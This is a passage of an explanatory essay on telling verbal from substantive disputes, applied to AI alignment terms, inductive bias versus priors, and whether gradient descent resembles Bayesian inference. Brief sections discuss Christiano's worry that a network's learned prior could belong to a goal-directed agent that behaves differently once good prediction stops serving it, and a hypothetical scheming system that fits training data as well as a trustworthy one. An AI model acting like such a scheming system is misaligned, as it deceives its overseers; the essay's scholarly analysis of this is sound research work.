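
Chalmers applies the same advice to his own terminology. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a revised version of the paper, he says that if anyone denies that deferential cases like Guido's are verbal, he could call them "schmerbal disputes" instead, since nothing substantive depends on the word "verbal".

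### Vocabulary exhaustion

The method can fail because the parties run out of words, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. He imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". Its speakers could disagree about whether somebody is tall because they disagree about the person's height, but if they banned "tall" they would have no way to express that disagreement. A language with only one moral word, "good", would cause a similar problem.

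English has so many words that two people should rarely run out of them completely, but a milder shortage probably isn't rare in new technical fields. Two researchers may each have noticed something about how a network behaves and have only one loose word for it, such as "understanding". If they ban the word too early, they may fail to state a disagreement that they could state a year later, once somebody has worked out how to measure the behaviour. Failing to restate a dispute is therefore weaker evidence that it is verbal when few people have tried to describe the subject carefully.

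### Bedrock concepts

Chalmers thinks that in English the serious exceptions involve bedrock concepts, which are so basic that we can't restate the substantive disputes about them in more basic terms. In his first example, a follower of Kant says that an act is right if it has a certain property to do with duty, and a consequentialist says that an act is right if it has a certain property to do with its results. If we call these properties right₁ and right₂, the two may still disagree about whether people always ought to do what is right₁, but "ought" is hardly more basic than "right". If they ban "ought" and every other moral word, they may find that they agree about all the remaining facts and can't state any disagreement.

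A result like this was a sign that the dispute over "physicalism" was verbal. Chalmers thinks it would be a mistake to conclude the same about morality. Intuitively, the two sides still disagree about what people ought to do, but they have given up the words they need to say so.

Chalmers gives two more examples. People who agree about how mice behave and how their brains work may disagree about whether mice are conscious, and if they ban "conscious" they can only fall back on phrases like "have experiences". The philosophers who disagree about whether tables exist may find no other way to put the question once they give up "exist". Chalmers's other candidates include negation, laws of nature, the concepts expressed by "I" and "now", and possibly explanation. His paper also lists concepts of space and time, though in slides for a talk on the same subject he says he doesn't think they qualify.

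A concept can be bedrock even if it does not stand for anything physically or metaphysically basic. The concept of consciousness, for example, could be bedrock even if consciousness turns out to depend entirely on the brain. Conversely, an electron's charge may be a fundamental property, but the concept of charge is not bedrock, because physicists can restate a dispute about charge as one about how the electron behaves.

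Someone losing an argument about physicalism could declare "physicalism" a bedrock concept and refuse to restate the claim. Chalmers says that people can only rarely appeal to bedrock. He thinks most words are like "car". If two people agree about everything they can say of an object without using "car" or a near synonym, but still disagree about whether it is a car, their dispute is clearly verbal. If he is right about most words, people can keep replacing them until they reach either agreement or a bedrock concept.

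But he has no reliable way to tell which concepts are bedrock. Some evidence that a concept is bedrock is that it keeps appearing in analyses of other concepts and resists analysis itself, or that people have searched at length for an underlying disagreement and found none. Philosophers also ask whether one could know all the other facts and still find the question open. These tests are fallible, and their results depend heavily on one's other views. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for instance, holds that once we have settled what a creature can detect, report and think about, any further question about its consciousness is empty.

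Other critics doubt that there are any bedrock concepts. Perhaps our concepts form a web, in which we can explain "murder" using "ought" or "ought" using "murder", and neither is more basic. Chalmers replies that even then, whole families of concepts could be bedrock, because people might be unable to state some moral disputes without using moral words. Herman Cappelen, a philosopher who works on how to assess and improve concepts, holds that no concept is beyond revision. That may be true, but it doesn't seem to rule out bedrock concepts, because we could revise what we mean by "ought" and still be unable to restate our disputes about what people ought to do without moral words.

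If some concepts are bedrock, Hirsch's principle of charity can also give the wrong result. One community might say that only humans are conscious and another that flies are conscious, though both are reflective and well informed about biology. Under the principle, we would conclude that they mean different things by "conscious", since otherwise one of them is making an enormous mistake. Chalmers argues that if the concept is bedrock, they could easily mean the same thing, and one of them could be wrong.

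### What an AI system ought to value

Disputes about AI alignment often lead to disagreements about the moral "ought", where the test is least reliable. Suppose two people are designing an AI system that will decide which patients a hospital treats first. One says that it ought to save as many years of life as possible. The other says that it ought to give every patient the same chance. They agree about how many patients would live under each rule, what the law requires and how the families would react. If they ban "ought", "should", "fair", "good" and all other moral words, they may have no sentence left to disagree about. Someone who applied the test mechanically would conclude that their dispute was verbal, even though they want to build different systems and the choice between them would affect which patients die.

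The word "aligned" is unlikely to be bedrock. One of the designers might call the system aligned if it does what the hospital's managers intend, and the other might call it aligned if it does what is best for patients. If they agree about what the managers intend, what is best for patients and what the system does, any remaining dispute about whether it is aligned is verbal. But they may disagree about what is best, which is a moral question. Restating a dispute about alignment can therefore turn it into an ordinary question about how a system behaves, a moral question that nobody can restate any further, or both.

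Some uses of "ought" don't express basic moral claims. If someone says that a medical AI ought to ask a doctor before changing a dose, they may only mean that asking would prevent errors, which the hospital could test. People should separate out such uses before deciding that they have reached a basic moral disagreement, because otherwise they may give up on a question they could have answered.

Some philosophers hold that moral claims describe the speaker's own preferences. On that view, the designers' dispute might be verbal after all, since each designer would be accurately reporting a different preference. They would still have to decide which system to build, but they should decide differently, perhaps by bargaining or voting instead of looking for the right answer.

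### Changing the topic and controlling meanings

Cappelen makes two further objections in *Chalmers’s Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*. He accepts that the method of elimination is helpful, but argues that it isn't an account of conceptual engineering, the project of assessing and improving our concepts. He says it lacks a theory of topics and assumes that people control what their words mean.

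The worry about topics goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with exact ones. As McPherson and Plunkett (2024) explain, if someone gives an old word a new meaning and then uses it to answer a question, they may have answered a different question. Two people who argued about free will and now agree about freedom₁ and freedom₂ might wonder whether they have settled their dispute or just stopped talking about it.

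Chalmers partly answers this in the third step of his method, which requires that settling the new sentence would help settle the old one. This keeps the parties from switching to an unrelated subject on which they happen to agree. The step gives no general criterion for when two sentences are about the same topic, and its strict version relies on a notion of explanation that Chalmers leaves largely undefined. But a test for verbal disputes may not need a full theory of topics. If the parties can say what they wanted to know about free will, such as whether the thief deserves punishment, they can check whether the new sentences answer that question.

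It is also unclear whether Cappelen has a better theory. His framework for conceptual engineering does without concepts, but Sawyer argues in *The role of concepts in fixing language* that we need them to explain how people can stay on the same topic while their words change. Schroeter and Schroeter (2020) also raise doubts about Cappelen's account of how topics continue through a debate, in *Inscrutability and Its Discontents*.

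The objection about control applies most directly to subscripting. The parties announce that "freedom₁" will mean the ability to do what one wants, but announcing this may not fix the word's meaning, especially after other people start using it. Chalmers concedes something similar, that words introduced by stipulation soon "take on lives of their own". A researcher who reads about "alignment₁" in someone else's paper may have only a rough idea of the original definition.

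The basic method is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't require any new words. The parties can treat "freedom₁" as shorthand and write out "the ability to do what one wants" whenever a misunderstanding seems possible. Cappelen could reply that nobody controls the meanings of "ability" and "wants" either. That is true, but the parties only need to understand these words in the same way, which doesn't require controlling their meanings. Cappelen also defends the more radical claim that reference, the relation between words and the things they stand for, is inscrutable. If so, even checking for a shared understanding might be hopeless. Schroeter and Schroeter argue that we should reject this claim, and that without it his most radical conclusions about conceptual engineering lose their support.

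### Vermeulen's repairs and vital disputes

Vermeulen approves of the method because it doesn't ask people to define their words, but she finds faults in the looser version of the third step. In one of her cases, Hanna says that John doesn't have a car. Muriel, who has confused "car" with "cat", says that he does, meaning a cat. The dispute is only partly verbal, because Muriel also thinks that John has just bought a BMW. Hanna restates her view by saying that John no longer has his Toyota. Muriel could agree with this and correct her English, and still reject Hanna's original sentence because of the BMW. Yet the question about the Toyota is clearly relevant, because Hanna would be wrong if John still had it.

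Vermeulen proposes dropping the requirement that agreeing that the new sentence is true would lead the disputants to agree that the old one is true. This works for her example but not in general. Suppose they discuss the positive sentences instead, "John has a car" and "John still has his Toyota". If they agreed that the Toyota sentence is true, they would agree that he has a car, but if they agreed that it is false, they might still disagree about whether he has one. It would be better to accept a new sentence if agreeing that it is true, or agreeing that it is false, would settle the original.

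Her other case, which returns to Muriel's use of "beamer" for a video projector, is harder to repair. Suppose Hanna also believes that John hasn't bought a projector, so she and Muriel substantively disagree about that. If they came to agree that he had bought one, they still shouldn't agree that he had bought a "beamer", because in English the word means a BMW. The looser version therefore misses a disagreement that the test should find. Vermeulen suggests referring to what each speaker meant, but isn't sure how to work this out. The problem seems manageable in practice, because when Muriel has to restate her claim without the word, she will mention a projector, and Hanna will say that he hasn't bought one of those either.

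Vermeulen's most important criticism would remain even if these repairs succeeded. Suppose one philosopher uses "terrorism" for political violence against non-combatants, and another for political violence meant to spread fear through a wider community. They argue about whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants. Elimination shows that their dispute is verbal, and they can stop. But the next two philosophers who discuss terrorism are likely to have the same argument, because nobody has decided which distinctions the debate needs words for. Vermeulen calls verbal disputes like this one vital. She thinks the right remedy is to revise the term to suit what people want it for, as Carnap recommended, and that looking up its current meaning wouldn't be enough. Even if a survey showed that "terrorism" means violence against non-combatants, we could still ask whether that is the morally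 important category.

This limits what elimination can do, but it isn't evidence that the method misdiagnoses disputes. Chalmers agrees that questions about what a word ought to mean can be substantive, and Vermeulen acknowledges that her proposal is in sympathy with his approach. Elimination also provides much of what the revision needs. Once the two philosophers have given up the word "terrorism", they can ask directly whether attacking non-combatants is worse than attacking soldiers in order to frighten everybody else. If they disagree about that, they have found a substantive moral dispute, and the answer should influence which distinction they name.

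### A checklist

Someone who suspects that a dispute is verbal could work through the following questions.

1. Which people are disagreeing, and about which sentence?
2. If they ban the suspect word and its close relatives, what can one of them still assert that the other denies?
3. Would settling that new sentence help to settle the original dispute other than by settling usage? If it wouldn't, is the new disagreement worth pursuing anyway?
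4. Does the new sentence contain another suspect word? If so, ban that one too.
5. Do the parties expect to observe different things?
6. Would they make different choices, even if no law, contract or prize depended on the word?
7. If nothing has turned up, could the word express a bedrock concept, or could the parties lack the vocabulary to say what they disagree about?

The fifth question is often the quickest to answer. Yudkowsky's companion essay *Disputing Definitions* points out that Albert and Barry don't disagree about anything that happens in the forest. If they left a recorder beside the tree, both would expect it to pick up the crash. If one of them expected silence, the dispute would be substantive. The test can fail if the parties use the disputed word in their predictions, because "I expect the system to be aligned" and "I expect it not to be" could describe the same expected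 behaviour.

When two people make the same predictions, differing choices are useful evidence that they still disagree about something substantive, as the two people designing the hospital system did. The sixth question excludes laws, contracts and prizes because these can make people act differently even when their dispute is purely verbal. For example, two campers might place opposite bets on whether the man goes round the squirrel while agreeing about every step he takes.

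A dispute can be substantive even if the two sides make the same predictions or act the same way. The hospital designers made the same predictions, and two people who disagree about whether mice are conscious might treat mice equally gently, one because they believe mice are conscious and the other as a precaution. In Chalmers's dispute about the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi, one party is wrong even though no computer will ever count that many digits and neither party has any reason to act differently.

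## Is an inductive bias the same thing as a prior?

Some machine learning writers use "inductive bias" and "prior" interchangeably. Others object that a learning method can favour one generalisation over another without containing anything like a probability distribution. Mira and Joel had a small version of this argument about their untrained network. Both terms have several established meanings, so whether the objection is right depends on which meanings we compare.

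### Two definitions of inductive bias

In *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky reports Mitchell's textbook definition, by which a learner's inductive bias consists of the assumptions we would have to add to its data to make its outputs follow logically. Suppose a program has seen one swan, which was white, and predicts that the next swan will be white. The prediction doesn't follow from the data alone, but it would if we added the assumption that all swans are the same colour, so that assumption is the program's inductive bias.

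On this definition, a program that only repeats its stored examples and gives no answer to any other question has no inductive bias, because its answers follow from the data alone. A program also needn't store its assumptions. The swan program might contain a single line of code that copies the last colour in its data, and we supply the assumption about swans when we describe what the program does.

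Mitchell's older, looser definition counts as bias any basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the examples. It covers a habit of trying short formulas first, or stopping a search early, even if nobody can restate the habit as an assumption. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and then broaden it further.

Yudkowsky suggested in 2007 that a more general view would identify inductive bias with a Bayesian's prior over sequences of observations. He imagines an urn of ten red and white balls. One person knows that it contains five of each and draws balls without putting them back. Another believes that somebody picked a number between 0 and 1 at random and used it as the chance of red for each ball. Before any ball is drawn, both give each draw a 50% chance of being red. After three reds in a row, the first person gives the next ball a 2/7 chance of being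 red, since two of the seven remaining balls are red, while the second person gives it a 4/5 chance.

At the start, the two people assigned the same probabilities to single balls but different probabilities to whole sequences. The person who knew the contents gave four reds in a row a probability of 1/42, and the other gave it 1/5.

Yudkowsky's proposal needs a small adjustment. Someone who thinks every sequence of colours is equally likely has a prior but never learns anything from the draws, just like the learner who treated all functions as equally likely. A reader pointed out in the comments that Yudkowsky was measuring bias by how far a prior differs from this even prior. It would be more accurate to identify an inductive bias with whatever makes a prior uneven.

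### From predictions to a prior over sequences

Suppose a program does nothing except give a probability for the colour of the next ball. It has no list of hypotheses, but we can still work out a probability for any sequence by multiplying its successive predictions. Laplace's rule, for example, gives red a probability of

(reds so far + 1) / (draws so far + 2)

This is 1/2 before the first draw and 2/3 after one red, so the probability of red-red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

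Someone could instead start with a uniform prior on p, the urn's proportion of red balls, and put each ball back after drawing it. They would find the probability of red-red by averaging p² over all values of p from 0 to 1, which also gives 1/3. The two methods agree on every longer sequence too, so nobody could tell which one a program was using from its predictions alone.

The multiplication works for any rule that gives probabilities for the next observation, and the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends it to infinite sequences. As *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022) explains, we can choose any distribution for the first observation, and any distribution for each later observation given the ones before it. Together these choices fix the distribution of the whole sequence. A language model gives a probability for each possible next fragment of text,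 so it defines a probability for every text in the same way.

A prior over sequences describes how a learner behaves, and the learner needn't contain it. Tyrrell_McAllister (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Priors as Mathematical Objects*, reproduces a summary of another of Yudkowsky's 2007 essays, which describes a prior as formally "just a giant look-up table" of sequences and their probabilities. The table has 1,024 entries for ten draws of two colours and more than 10⁹⁰ for 300 draws, so no physical learner could store the larger table.

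Some statisticians would say that the same situation involves no prior. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian predictive inference without a prior*, specify the successive predictions directly and count not having to select a prior as an advantage. By "prior" they mean a distribution over the possible probability laws behind the data. Yudkowsky would say that they have selected a prior, because their predictions fix a probability for every sequence. They would hardly deny that the predictions do this, since they cite the theorem that proves it. The two sides would no longer contradict each other if each specified whether it meant a "prior over sequences" or a "prior over laws".

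A related, substantive question is whether it is better to choose predictions or a prior over laws. Berti and colleagues argue that when prediction is the goal, it makes more sense to think about how the next observation depends on earlier ones, since people can observe these but not a law. A statistician who mainly wants to estimate a hidden quantity might reasonably prefer to start with a prior over it. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) calls the direct choice of predictions "reverse Bayes rule prediction" and says that people often do it without recognising it.

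Yudkowsky's identification works for any learner that gives a probability for each next observation, but less well for learners that give only an answer. The swan program outputs "white", which we could read as a probability of 1 or of 0.9, and each reading implies a different prior. A learner can also contradict its own prior. Suppose a program follows Laplace's rule for single balls but uses a separate routine for pairs that gives red-red a probability of 1/4. Its predictions for single balls still define a prior over sequences, but that prior doesn't describe everything the program does.

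### Priors over a fixed proportion

In a textbook urn problem, the prior is usually a distribution over the unknown proportion of red balls, which stays fixed from draw to draw. Not every rule for predicting the next ball comes from such a prior. If the proportion of red is p, then red-red-blue and red-blue-red both have probability p²(1 − p), and averaging over different values of p can't make the two sequences differ. A rule that comes from such a prior must therefore give them the same probability. Laplace's rule meets this requirement, since it gives each of them 1/12.

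A different rule gives red and blue 1/2 each on the first draw, and after that gives 0.9 to a repeat of the last colour. Red-red-blue then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, but red-blue-red has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. The order of the colours matters, so no prior over a fixed proportion yields this rule. The rule still defines a prior over sequences, and it has an inductive bias.

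A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti goes in the other direction, from predictions to a prior. It applies if the draws could go on for ever and a learner's probability for a sequence never depends on the order of the colours. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. The theorem implies that exactly one prior over the proportion reproduces the learner's probabilities. According to *Asymptotics of predictive distributions driven by sample means and variances* (2024), selecting a prior and selecting the predictions are equivalent strategies in the exchangeable case.

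Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, warn against reading the theorem as a claim about urns. The learner makes the same predictions as someone who thinks a lottery decided the urn's contents, but nobody has to believe there was a lottery. Exchangeability describes how the learner uses information.

The theorem also requires that the draws could continue indefinitely. It doesn't apply to someone who knows that a ten-ball urn contains five balls of each colour, because the balls run out after ten draws. This person also ignores order, and gives two reds in a row a probability of 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9. Anyone with a prior over a fixed proportion p of red balls who gives the first ball a 1/2 chance of being red must give two reds a probability of at least 1/4, because the average of p² is never smaller than the square of the average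 of p.

Someone who thinks that every inductive bias is a prior could reply that a prior over fixed proportions is the wrong kind of prior to use. For the rule that favours repeats, the hypotheses could be about how often colours repeat, with all the probability on "nine times in ten". Priors over repeat rates are not artificial, because a person who had no idea how often colours repeat could treat every rate as equally likely and apply Laplace's rule to the rate instead of the proportion. They would give red-red-blue a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12 and red-blue-red 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/6.

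But if we can choose the hypotheses after seeing the rule, we can always find a prior that matches it. We can use the single hypothesis that the observations follow this rule, and give it a probability of 1. So the claim that an inductive bias is a prior can only be wrong if somebody first says what the prior is over. For example, the bias towards repeats is a prior over repeat rates but not over a fixed proportion.

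### A regression with one data point

The same question arises for methods that adjust weights. Take a learner that predicts y by multiplying x by a single weight w, so that its line passes through the origin, and give it one data point. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 chooses the w that minimises

(y − wx)² + w²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = xy / (x² + 1).

This penalty is equivalent to a prior in the strict sense. Suppose we believe beforehand that w follows a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on 0 with variance 1, and that y is wx plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then half the ridge score plus a constant, so ridge regression picks the most probable w.

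Gradient descent can also keep w small if it stops early. Suppose it starts at w = 0 and takes one step on the unpenalised error (y − wx)² with a learning rate of 0.25. The slope at w = 0 is −2xy, so the step ends at w = 0.25 × 2xy = 0.5xy. Stopping after one step is an inductive bias because it steers the learner towards small weights. A ridge penalty of 2 − x² would give the same w.

| x | y | w from ridge, penalty 1 | w from one gradient step | Penalty that would match the step |
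|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −2 |

The two methods agree when x = 1, whatever y is. When x = 2, a weight of 0.5 would fit the point perfectly, but the step overshoots to 1. Matching this would require a negative penalty, which rewards large weights and corresponds to no Gaussian prior.

A prior of some other shape wouldn't help. One gradient step gives w = 1 both for the point x = 1, y = 2 and for the point x = 2, y = 1. At the first point, a weight of 1 predicts 1, which is too low, so a prior that made w = 1 the most probable value given the data would have to pull the weight down. At the second, the same weight predicts 2, which is too high, so the prior would have to pull the weight up. If the noise is the same in both cases, no smooth prior can do both at w = 1.

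Taking more steps changes the size of the matching penalty but doesn't make it constant. After two steps, the penalty is 1/3 at x = 1 and about 0.82 at x = 0.5.

A defender of the identity could allow priors that depend on the inputs. Statisticians sometimes use such priors, for example so that their results don't depend on the units of x. The learner can also know x before it sees y, so the prior needn't depend on the answer. But the defender then gives up the idea that the prior is an opinion about w held before seeing any data. A person who believed that w was probably small would have no reason to change their mind on learning that x was 0.5 rather than 1. Yet the variance of the matching prior falls from 1 to about 0.57, and we can only find this out by working out what the gradient step does. If x is above about 1.41, no prior matches.

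The order of the data also makes it hard to equate an inductive bias with a prior. Suppose that x is always 1, w starts at 0, and the learner takes one step for each data point, moving w halfway to the latest y. If y is 1 and then 0, w goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If y is 0 and then 1, w stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. Someone who updates a fixed prior over w, and treats the noise in each observation as independent, would reach the same posterior in either order.

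A wider sense of "prior" can accommodate this behaviour. Exponential smoothing, which Berti and colleagues discuss, also mixes the previous prediction with a contribution from the latest observation. Its early predictions can depend on the order of the observations, but the sequences it defines become exchangeable in the limit. Fortini and Petrone interpret some step-by-step algorithms the same way and offer gradient descent on one observation at a time as a new example. So a learner like this can have a prior over sequences even though no fixed prior over w explains its behaviour. Experiments are needed to tell whether the training of real networks resembles Bayesian updating.

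### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem might seem to show that every sensible learner has a prior. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better for at least one possible truth. The theorem implies that, under suitable conditions, every admissible rule is either the best rule for some prior or a limit of such rules. If there are only finitely many possible truths, limits aren't needed.

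In Ruth and Omar's example, 80% of the balls in urn A and 20% of the balls in urn B are red. If the rest are blue, someone who sees one ball and has to guess the urn could always guess A, always guess B, guess A on red and B on blue, or guess B on red and A on blue. Whichever urn it is, the last rule is wrong 80% of the time, while guessing A on red and B on blue is wrong 20% of the time. The last rule is therefore inadmissible.

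The other three rules are admissible, and each is best for some prior. Always guessing B is best for anyone whose prior for A is below 0.2, such as Omar. Always guessing A is best for anyone whose prior for A is above 0.8. Guessing A on red and B on blue is best for anyone in between, including Ruth.

The theorem shows that an admissible learner acts as if it had some prior together with some view of how bad each mistake is. This doesn't make an inductive bias the same thing as a prior. Someone who guesses A on red and B on blue could have a prior of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, so the rule doesn't pick out one prior. Which priors fit the rule also depends on how bad each mistake is. Ruth should always guess B, despite her even prior, if wrongly guessing A is more than four times as bad as wrongly guessing B.

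It gives no such guarantee for inadmissible rules, and there is little reason to expect a learner with limited training to be admissible. For example, the single gradient step is inadmissible when x = 2. It then estimates w as 0.5 × 2 × y = y. If the noise has variance 1, the expected squared error of this estimate is w² + 1, while the expected squared error of y/2 is 1/4 for every w.

### Is it trivial to say that a learner has a prior?

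In Yudkowsky's sense, almost any program that assigns probabilities has a prior, however foolish those probabilities are. One example is a program that gives red a probability of 0.99 on every prime-numbered draw and 0.01 on all the others. This sense is so broad that saying a neural network has a prior tells us little more than that it makes probabilistic predictions.

This objection succeeds against the bare claim that a learner has a prior, but saying which prior it has can be very informative. Both people with the urn of ten balls had priors, and if we had known which ones, we could have predicted that they would react to three reds in opposite ways. Similarly, the claim that a network's prior favours functions with short descriptions could be false.

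A stricter theory of priors would also give the word "prior" more content. *Testing for Priors* describes objective Bayesians, who hold that a prior must meet norms beyond obeying the laws of probability. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, for example, held that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. The claim that a network has the prior Jaynes would require is demanding, and probably false of most networks.

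Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Bayesian models of cognition treat perception and reasoning as ways of combining a prior with evidence. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that much of this work had too little contact with evidence about how the mind works. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected that modellers can choose priors and other assumptions so freely that they can fit almost any behaviour after the fact. Thomas Griffiths and three co-authors replied that experiments can test specific Bayesian models, but that researchers should judge the framework itself by its usefulness.

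Part of this dispute may be verbal. If "people are Bayesian" only means that some prior would reproduce their behavior, critics could accept the claim and call it empty. The claim needs evidence about the brain if it means that the brain represents probabilities and updates them. But even if both sides gave up the word "Bayesian", they could still disagree about whether the models predict new results or only fit old ones, and whether simpler models without priors would do just as well.

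The same standard is useful for neural networks. Researchers could estimate which functions an untrained network's random weights favour and use that estimate to predict what the network will learn. A wrong prediction would be informative, whereas a prior inferred from the trained network would almost certainly fit it.

### Replacing the prior

"Inductive bias" and "prior" can be interchangeable in some senses, but they can suggest different remedies. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior. He thinks this makes networks need more data and generalise in ways that people wouldn't endorse. He uses "prior" broadly, to cover whatever the training process favours, such as networks with small weights or ones that gradient descent finds easily.

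His worry is clearest for universal priors, which give some probability to the output of every possible program. For any rival prior Q that a computer could calculate, a universal prior P gives each sequence x at least some fixed fraction of the probability that Q gives it:

P(x) > c × Q(x)

The constant c is the same for every x. With enough data, any two universal priors lead to the same conclusions, but with limited data the choice between them matters.

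Christiano imagines a universal prior based on a clumsy programming language in which programmers have to repeat each character ten times. Suppose the best explanation of some data would take 100 characters in a sensible language. Written directly in the clumsy language, it takes 1,000. But if an interpreter for the sensible language takes 50 characters before repetition, a program could use 500 characters for the interpreter and 100 for the explanation, or 600 in all. A prior that favours short programs will favour the 600-character program, so the learner will have found a better prior inside the original one.

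Christiano fears that the better prior could belong to an agent with its own goals. Such an agent might predict well because doing so serves its goals, and it could behave very differently when that stopped being true. He therefore wants to give the original system a prior good enough that no such agent could outperform it.

His companion post, *Learning the prior*, sketches a way to do this. Suppose that we have far more past data than any person could read, and want to answer questions about the future. People write candidate texts, Z, which contain background assumptions about how the world works. For each text, people judge how plausible it is and what they would predict about individual cases if they took it for granted. Networks learn to imitate these judgements, so that a computer can search for the text that maximises

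log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over the past cases

People, or networks imitating them, then use the winning text to answer the new questions. The prior in this formula is a distribution over hypotheses, which are the texts, so Christiano proposes replacing a prior in the wide sense with one in the strict sense.

An obvious objection is that the imitating networks would have the same strange biases as any other network. Christiano answers that people can supply judgements about a random sample of the questions the networks will face, so the networks don't have to extrapolate to new kinds of questions. He accepts that this ensures good answers only on average, and that failures too rare to appear in training need another solution. *Notes on Learning the prior* treats the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan for alignment.

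Calling the network's tendencies a "prior" makes it natural to look for more reasonable beliefs to replace them, while calling them an "inductive bias" makes it more natural to change the network's design, its data or the point at which training stops. Both remedies are available whichever word we use. Without the word "prior", we can still say that networks generalise in ways that careful people wouldn't, and that people should judge the background assumptions themselves. We can also ask whether Christiano's method would work as well as ordinary training, which he regards as an open problem.

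The word "prior" can also cause confusion when training has several stages. Suppose Mira says that adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training text will change a model's prior, and Joel replies, as Yudkowsky did to his reader, that priors don't update. Mira means the tendencies the model will bring to its next stage of training, while Joel means the probabilities set by the random initial weights, before any training.

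Joel may also have a substantive point, one that doesn't depend on what he or Mira calls a prior. Suppose a trustworthy system and a scheming system would predict the training text equally well, and the scheming one was three times as probable before training. Under Bayes' rule, it will still be three times as probable after training, however much text there is. Mira could give an equally substantive answer, either that some texts do favour one system over the other or that training doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

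### "Inductive bias" and high-level traits

*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a 2025 research agenda for large language models, asks which policies a model tends to learn when several would do about equally well in training. On Mitchell's older definition, this is a question about inductive bias. The agenda first calls it that, but then avoids the term and uses "generalization propensities" instead.

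In the comments, a reader asked about the term "inductive bias", which they had understood to refer to something much lower-level than scheming. The reader suggested that they might have misunderstood the term, that the author might be using it as a metaphor, or that the author might believe low-level biases can explain traits like scheming.

The author agreed that "inductive bias" usually refers to something lower-level and said this was why they tried to avoid the term. This quickly settled the verbal part of the disagreement. Mitchell's older definition is not restricted to low-level features, so a preference for honest policies over scheming ones would be an inductive bias if both fit the training data equally well. But many researchers evidently associate the term with properties like smoothness, so a new name may prevent misunderstandings.

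The reader's third suggestion raises a substantive question that the new name doesn't answer. The author expects that any account of high-level traits must be consistent with theories of simpler kinds of generalisation, but doubts that those theories will be enough and wants to study the traits directly. Under the agenda, researchers would give models a narrow training signal and test how they behave outside it. They would then filter the early training data, or train the model towards a particular character, and test whether its behaviour changes. They could run these tests without deciding whether to call the results inductive biases, priors or propensities. To find out whether low-level biases explain the results, they would also have to use a theory of those biases to predict a model's behaviour before training it.

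## Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian inference?

Mira and Joel disagree about whether gradient descent keeps the preferences that a network's random starting weights give it. This disagreement doesn't depend on what they mean by "prior" or "inductive bias". Researchers have tested the question on small networks, with mixed results.

### Three distributions over functions

The prior over functions gives each function the probability that randomly drawn weights compute it. In the toy network with two weights, that probability was 4/36 for "multiply by 6".

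The Bayesian posterior is this prior updated on the training data, which rule out every function that makes a mistake on them. In principle, researchers can sample from the posterior by repeatedly drawing random weights until the network fits the data, a method they call guess and check.

Training may produce a different distribution. To estimate it, researchers use gradient descent to train many networks from different random weights until each fits the data, then count how often each function results.

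If training finds each function about as often as guess and check does, the inductive bias comes from the weights' starting distribution and the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers). Otherwise, gradient descent adds a bias of its own. In this invented example, only four functions fit the training data.

| Function | Mistakes on 100 test images | Prior | Posterior | Training, if it matches | Training, if it differs |
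|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.0080 | 80% | 78% | 10% |
| B | 5 | 0.0015 | 15% | 16% | 2% |
| C | 0 | 0.0004 | 4% | 5% | 88% |
| D | 20 | 0.0001 | 1% | 1% | 0% |

If gradient descent matched guess and check, it would average about 2.6 mistakes here. In the last column, it averages 0.3 and usually finds C, which guess and check would find only one time in 25.

Two methods can average nearly the same number of mistakes and still find different functions. If training found B half the time and C the other half, it would average 2.5 mistakes, almost the same as guess and check, without ever finding A. So finding the same functions is stronger evidence of a match than being equally accurate.

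### Counting the functions that training finds

Early work looked for conditions under which training would sample from the posterior over weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small random batch of examples, so its path is noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with steps that don't shrink over time. SGD first moves towards the best weights and then fluctuates near them. With suitable settings, the weights it visits approximate a sample from the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would follow a known sampling process if its noise were constant and equally strong in every direction.

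Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that the noise in real training isn't equally strong in every direction. They asked how closely training matches Bayesian inference, and they compared functions rather than weights. Many parameter settings compute the same function, so training could find functions at the rates Bayesian inference predicts even if it didn't do so for weights.

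Mingard and colleagues' main experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones. They ran this training a million times from different random weights and recorded how the network labelled the same 100 test images each time. Two networks counted as computing the same function if their labels matched on all 100 images. This simplification still leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

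Drawing random weights until a network fit 10,000 training images would take far too long, so the researchers approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process. As layers get wider, the outputs of random networks on any fixed set of images approach a multidimensional bell curve. The formula for this curve lets researchers calculate a posterior and sample from it without drawing any weights. The formula is exact only for infinitely wide layers.

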